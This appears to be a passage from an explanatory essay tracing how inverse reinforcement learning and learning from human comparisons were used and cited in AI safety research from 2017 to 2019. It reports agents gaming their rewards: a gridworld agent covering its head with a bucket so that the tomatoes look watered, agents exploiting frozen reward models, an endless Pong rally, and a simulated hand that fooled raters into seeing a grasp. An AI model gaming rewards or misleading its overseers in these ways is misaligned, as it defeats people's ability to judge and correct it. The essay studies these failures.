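If the totals are 2 and 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. The taxi researchers' formula for routes has the same form, with costs in place of rewards. The program then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more.

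People also make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. To allow for this, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is a random guess, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71 and caps the prediction at 95 per cent, however large the gap in reward.

As with routes, only the difference between the two clips' total rewards matters. The clips are the same length, so adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both totals equally. The answers don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the researchers shifted the rewards to average zero.

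Comparisons can provide evidence about choices that demonstrations don't cover. In the toll-road example, a month of identical commutes left open whether the driver would pay 3 to save 2 minutes. A researcher could show the driver both trips and ask which is better. The answer would be direct evidence of how the driver weighs time against money, even if the driver had never used that road. In the 2017 experiments, though, the clips came from the agent's own attempts, so people could judge only the kinds of behaviour it had already tried.

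To use people's time well, the program trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, then had people compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this method crude and found that it made the results worse on some tasks.

### What an hour of judging could teach

| Task | Comparisons made by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
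| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed, from failure on Qbert to better than ordinary training on Enduro |
| Backflips by a one-legged simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| A simulated runner moving on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro, a racing game | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

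The experiments in the first two rows tested whether the method could recover a goal already written down. The researchers hid the simulator's reward or the game's score from the program and used it afterwards to grade the result. People usually took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $36 for labour at the American minimum wage and $25 for computing.

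In the standard version of these robot tasks, a trial ends when the robot falls over, which gives the program a hidden clue that falling is bad. The researchers also removed such endings so that the program would have to learn this from people. Few earlier robot projects had worked as hard to separate what the program learned from what its designers supplied.

Human feedback sometimes trained agents better than the true reward did. The researchers asked people to prefer clips in which Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, stood upright, and the robot learned more from their choices than from a program that chose according to the true reward. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent through a stage that it rarely got past by trial and error.

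The backflip became the best-known result because it had no ready-made reward. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person judged it for less than an hour. The researchers also took two hours to write a backflip reward function by hand, which worked but produced a flip they thought was much less elegant.

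These experiments are good evidence that people can communicate a goal to a machine without writing it down or acting it out, but weaker evidence that a machine can learn what people value. The contractors who judged most of the standard tasks had received a one- or two-sentence description of each, so they were reporting which clip fitted someone else's goal. The researchers judged the backflips, the one-legged running, the driving alongside other cars and two of the standard robot tasks. Each result with human judges came from a single run.

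### Where the 2017 paper placed earlier work

Near the start of their paper, Christiano and colleagues write that IRL can extract a reward function from demonstrations of a task, and cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. They then object that neither IRL nor imitation applies directly to tasks that people would struggle to perform themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman shape.

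This practical objection is narrower than the argument that behaviour can't reveal values. The helicopter engineers had run into a version of it with "chaos", the one manoeuvre they had to work out themselves because their pilot hadn't demonstrated it.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano and colleagues cite guided cost learning, the method behind the robot arm that poured almonds, as one of several recent efforts to learn rewards with large neural networks. They describe cooperative IRL as a broader framework and their own method as the special case where the person can only state preferences. They don't cite the helicopter or taxi driver research. The research they consider closest to theirs, from 2012 and 2014, had people rank a machine's whole attempts rather than short clips. Compared with that research, the new experiments collected about a hundred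 times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

The paper uses the robot work as background. It motivates learning from people with a concern about misaligned machines, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and then presents its own evidence.

### The helicopter becomes a suggestion

Later in 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues) mentions the helicopters again. The paper presents a set of small test environments for safety problems, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent sees one reward, and the researchers grade it with a second score that it can't see. In one environment, the agent's job is to water tomatoes, and it receives reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Both standard learning programs that the researchers tried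 learned to use the bucket.

The 2010 helicopter paper comes up in the discussion of a different environment, where a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island. Both programs eventually learned the route, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Leike and colleagues list several ways to avoid this, such as penalizing risk or adding a fail-safe that overrides dangerous moves. Another is to keep the agent close to situations that a human has demonstrated, for which they cite the helicopter paper and a newer paper on imitation.

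This is one option among several, and the authors don't say it would work on their island. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had cited related work by Abbeel and Ng for the same purpose a year earlier. MIRI's 2016 survey had presented the same helicopter paper as a success for IRL, but the authors don't repeat that claim.

As ways to learn goals, Leike and colleagues list IRL, with the taxi researchers' 2008 paper as one of two references, learning from demonstrations, with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, and learning from human feedback. They write that problems like the bucket would disappear if any of these methods could teach a machine the hidden score. They immediately explain that this hasn't happened because the methods need to work on larger and more varied problems with less data, and because an agent can still exploit a learned reward that is slightly wrong.

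### Bringing demonstrations back

Demonstrations remained useful after people began comparing behaviours. The clearest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to do many things right before scoring any points. An agent that moves at random achieves almost nothing in its clips, so a person can convey very little by comparing them.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with human comparisons of behaviour. The agent first copied recordings of an expert player, then improved using the comparisons. With up to 6,800 comparisons per game, it outperformed pure imitation in seven of nine games and the expert in two, Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Without them, the agent made no progress in the exploration games Montezuma's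 Revenge and Private Eye.

Ibarz and colleagues cite Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and the taxi paper as earlier IRL methods for learning from demonstrations. They describe one version of their own method as closely related to a form of IRL, because it automatically marks the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones. They cite the driving research as background to their algorithm and don't use it to argue that the algorithm should work.

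Atari games keep score, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with the real one, which nobody could do for the helicopter pilot or the taxi drivers. A later paper that reproduces the researchers' plots describes the alignment between the learned reward and the score as good in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and poor in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

In most of these experiments, however, a program, not a person, made the comparisons by picking the clip with the higher score. This is a sensible way to run many experiments, but it means the comparisons always match the goal exactly. When people judged the clips instead, the agent did better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was heading somewhere promising. They probably meant to encourage exploration, but they created "reward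 pits", where the agent repeated the same pointless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score doesn't do.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested learning a reward function and then holding it fixed. Ibarz and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who had co-written that paper, tested this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and the reward assigned by the models rose steeply while the agents' real scores collapsed.

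The 2017 experiments had produced a milder case. When people stopped giving feedback early, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept rallies going indefinitely. Continued feedback prevents this because people see the odd behaviour and rate it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only in the frozen models and limited their conclusion to Atari games.

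### A research plan that cites games

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made the largest claims for the new approach. It proposes building agents that do what a user intends by learning a reward model from the user's feedback and training the agent on it. For tasks too hard for a person to judge alone, such as writing a novel, it suggests using agents trained in the same way to help with the judging, for example by summarizing the plot and checking the grammar.

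The plan assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Earlier writers might have supported this assumption with robot experiments, but Leike and colleagues give two other reasons. Most people manage to learn what others intend, so it can't be too hard, and machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

They also offer what they call an existence proof. If there are any possible histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, then some reward function makes the agent produce them, namely one that gives reward only when the history so far is among them. The argument is valid, but it would be valid for any goal. They immediately note that it leaves open whether a model could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, or apply it correctly in new situations.

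They say that agents exploiting errors in a reward model may be the greatest weakness of their approach. To show that the problem is sometimes avoidable, they cite successful experiments in gridworlds, in Atari games and in the control of simulated bodies. MIRI's survey had used the helicopter experiments in the same way two years earlier, as examples of tasks on which the method had worked. Alongside these successes, they include a plot from Ibarz and colleagues of an agent exploiting a frozen reward model.

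Leike and colleagues discuss IRL in its own section, among the alternatives. They treat it as a kind of reward modelling that uses recorded behaviour as feedback, and identify two shortcomings. The first is that the behaviour doesn't determine the reward, and here they cite much of the literature on identifiability. The second is that people don't act in order to be informative. They point out that it is easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days while a robot watches.

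Leike and colleagues also use IRL to describe machines. An agent may fail to pursue even a perfect reward model, perhaps because it has explored too little. To define the size of this failure, they imagine a perfect IRL program that watches the agent and infers which reward it seems to be maximizing. The failure is the difference between that reward and the reward model, which the designers have to close.

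| Text | IRL and robot research cited | Role | Examples of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 2000 theory paper, cooperative IRL, guided cost learning | Background | Their own games and simulated robots |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017 | 2010 helicopters, 2008 taxi model, 2004 algorithm | Options among several | None |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | 2000 theory paper, 2004 algorithm, 2008 taxi model | Background | Their own games |
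| *Scalable agent alignment*, 2018 | 2000 theory paper, 2004 algorithm, guided cost learning | Alternatives and early prototypes | Gridworlds, games and simulated bodies |

None of the four papers uses a robot that learned from demonstrations as evidence that machines can learn human values. But Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind co-wrote all four, so the table reflects one group of researchers better than the whole field.

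### IRL on the same games

Safety writers cited the newer experiments partly because IRL did badly on the tasks everyone had started to use. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, reported that no IRL algorithm had reached human level on any Atari game, while ordinary reinforcement learning beat people on 70 per cent of them. They concluded that researchers had "substantially more powerful tools for optimizing known objectives than for learning the objectives themselves".

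IRL could help park a real car but not play a cartoonish racing game, partly because the game gives the program far more input to interpret. An Atari agent receives 28,224 numbers describing the screen, while even a demanding simulated humanoid needs only 376. The robotics researchers had usually reduced the situation further, to a few dozen features they knew were relevant. Games also tend to have abrupt rewards. A shot that misses the target by a pixel earns nothing, whereas a helicopter slightly off its path does only slightly worse.

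Tucker and colleagues adapted a leading inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method, in which one network learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's, and the learner is trained to make moves that the network can't distinguish from the expert's. They trained it on eight recordings of the expert, a program that already played well. In Catcher, a simple game of catching blocks with a paddle, the best versions played about as well as the expert. They called Catcher a useful proof of concept but "drastically simpler than most video games". In Enduro, the learner learned to accelerate and stay on the road but kept hitting other cars, and it scored far below the expert, which scored over 400.

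Russell, the best-known advocate of using IRL to learn human values, co-wrote this paper, which counts against the idea that IRL's supporters hid its failures. Tucker and colleagues also acknowledge that learning from comparisons had performed well on Atari games. They present their own approach as a way to avoid constantly asking users questions.

The two lines of research soon drew closer. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that leading IRL methods had failed on Atari games despite near-perfect demonstrations and extensive tuning, and that learning from comparisons took thousands of answers. It aims to learn a reward function that lets a program surpass its demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method was not designed to do this.

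### Retellings for a wider public

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the case for learning preferences from behaviour to general readers. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences*, a reader's summary of the book's last third, gives two examples: Russell's question about what a cricket is trying to achieve when it changes its walk on different ground, and a thought experiment in which a personal assistant learns whether its owner prefers a window or an aisle seat.

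In this summary, an IRL program adjusts its estimate of the reward until the estimate predicts the behaviour, then uses it to make predictions in new situations. The summary leaves out the problem that many different rewards can predict the old behaviour equally well. It does include the difficulty that people want different things from one minute to the next, and Russell's concession that a machine would need a much better understanding of human psychology than anyone has.

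Russell's slides from a talk that year (Future of Life Institute, 2019) define IRL and cooperative IRL and support the approach with theorems. The main theorem concerns a robot with an off-switch. Suppose the robot believes that a plan is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, the owner will let a good plan go ahead and stop a bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best to let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

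The result depends on an owner who can tell a good plan from a bad one. It doesn't show that any robot can form sensible beliefs about its owner, which experiments would have to establish. Russell's later work also relied on theorems, including the 2026 paper he co-wrote about a viewer who is still discovering a taste for thrillers.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular history of the field, discussed both the robot experiments and the comparisons. According to SuperSummary's study guide, his chapter on inference starts with toddlers who help strangers unasked, then moves on to Russell's question about how people walk. Christian next uses helicopter stunts and taxi driving to illustrate what IRL can do when there are experts to learn from. He then presents the experiment with pairs of clips as the answer to whether a machine could manage without demonstrations.

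That order is fair to the history, and it treats the dependence on experts as a real limit. The guide goes further. It describes robots that learned intricate tasks from demonstrations and says this suggests "IRL can potentially teach machines to understand and replicate human values". None of the safety papers from 2011 to 2017 had stated the inference so openly. The guide also lists piloting helicopters among tasks that need "a deep understanding of human preferences and intentions", although the helicopter engineers had chosen the reward weights by hand.

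A study guide is a secondhand source, and these sentences may reflect its writer more than Christian. The same guide reports his view that inferring human values accurately is "fraught with difficulties". Even so, it shows what a reader can conclude when the technical details are left out.

### What happened to the limits of the new experiments

The 2017 announcements were already less precise than the paper on some details. OpenAI introduced the method as an algorithm that "can infer what humans want", although the program had only learned to make a simulated robot do a flip. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), said that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough to train the system, "including teaching it entirely new complex behaviours", and gave backflips as the example. The paper states that its authors taught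 the backflip, but a reader of the announcement would assume that a non-expert had.

Both announcements also describe failures plainly. DeepMind's announcement reports that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. This is harsher than the paper, which reports that agents in Breakout improved substantially but never matched agents trained the ordinary way. The announcement also includes a video of the endless Pong rally and explains that the reward model had started extrapolating to situations nobody had judged.

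OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object. It only looked as though it was holding the object, and the people watching approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. The false grasp is a small working example of the false report that Soares had worried about. A person who compares clips can reward only what the clips show. Here the researchers knew where the hand really was, but somebody who relied on the machine for that information would not have noticed.

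The experiments also all took place in games and simulators, whereas the helicopters had done their flips in the air, with wind, worn parts and a risk of crashing. A simulated robot can fall over for 70 hours without damage or expense, so the backflip is weak evidence that the method would be safe or affordable on a physical machine.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian describes a neural network that steered a car for two hours between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie in the early 1990s by imitating a human driver. He adds that it did not control the accelerator or brakes and could not change lanes.

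The researchers closest to the work mostly acknowledged its limits. Leike and colleagues warned that their plan might fail and that, even if carried out, it would not guarantee an aligned agent. They also set aside the question of whose preferences the agent should follow, and considered only one agent with one user. Armstrong and Mindermann granted in 2018 that IRL can do well on many well-specified problems, but called current methods "fundamentally and philosophically incapable" of establishing a reasonable reward function for a human being.

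Their argument applies to comparisons too, because choosing between clips is also behaviour. The formula behind the reward model assumes that people usually prefer the better clip and that their mistakes are random. But the contractors who lured an agent into reward pits made consistent mistakes while trying to help, and the program learned those mistakes as the goal.
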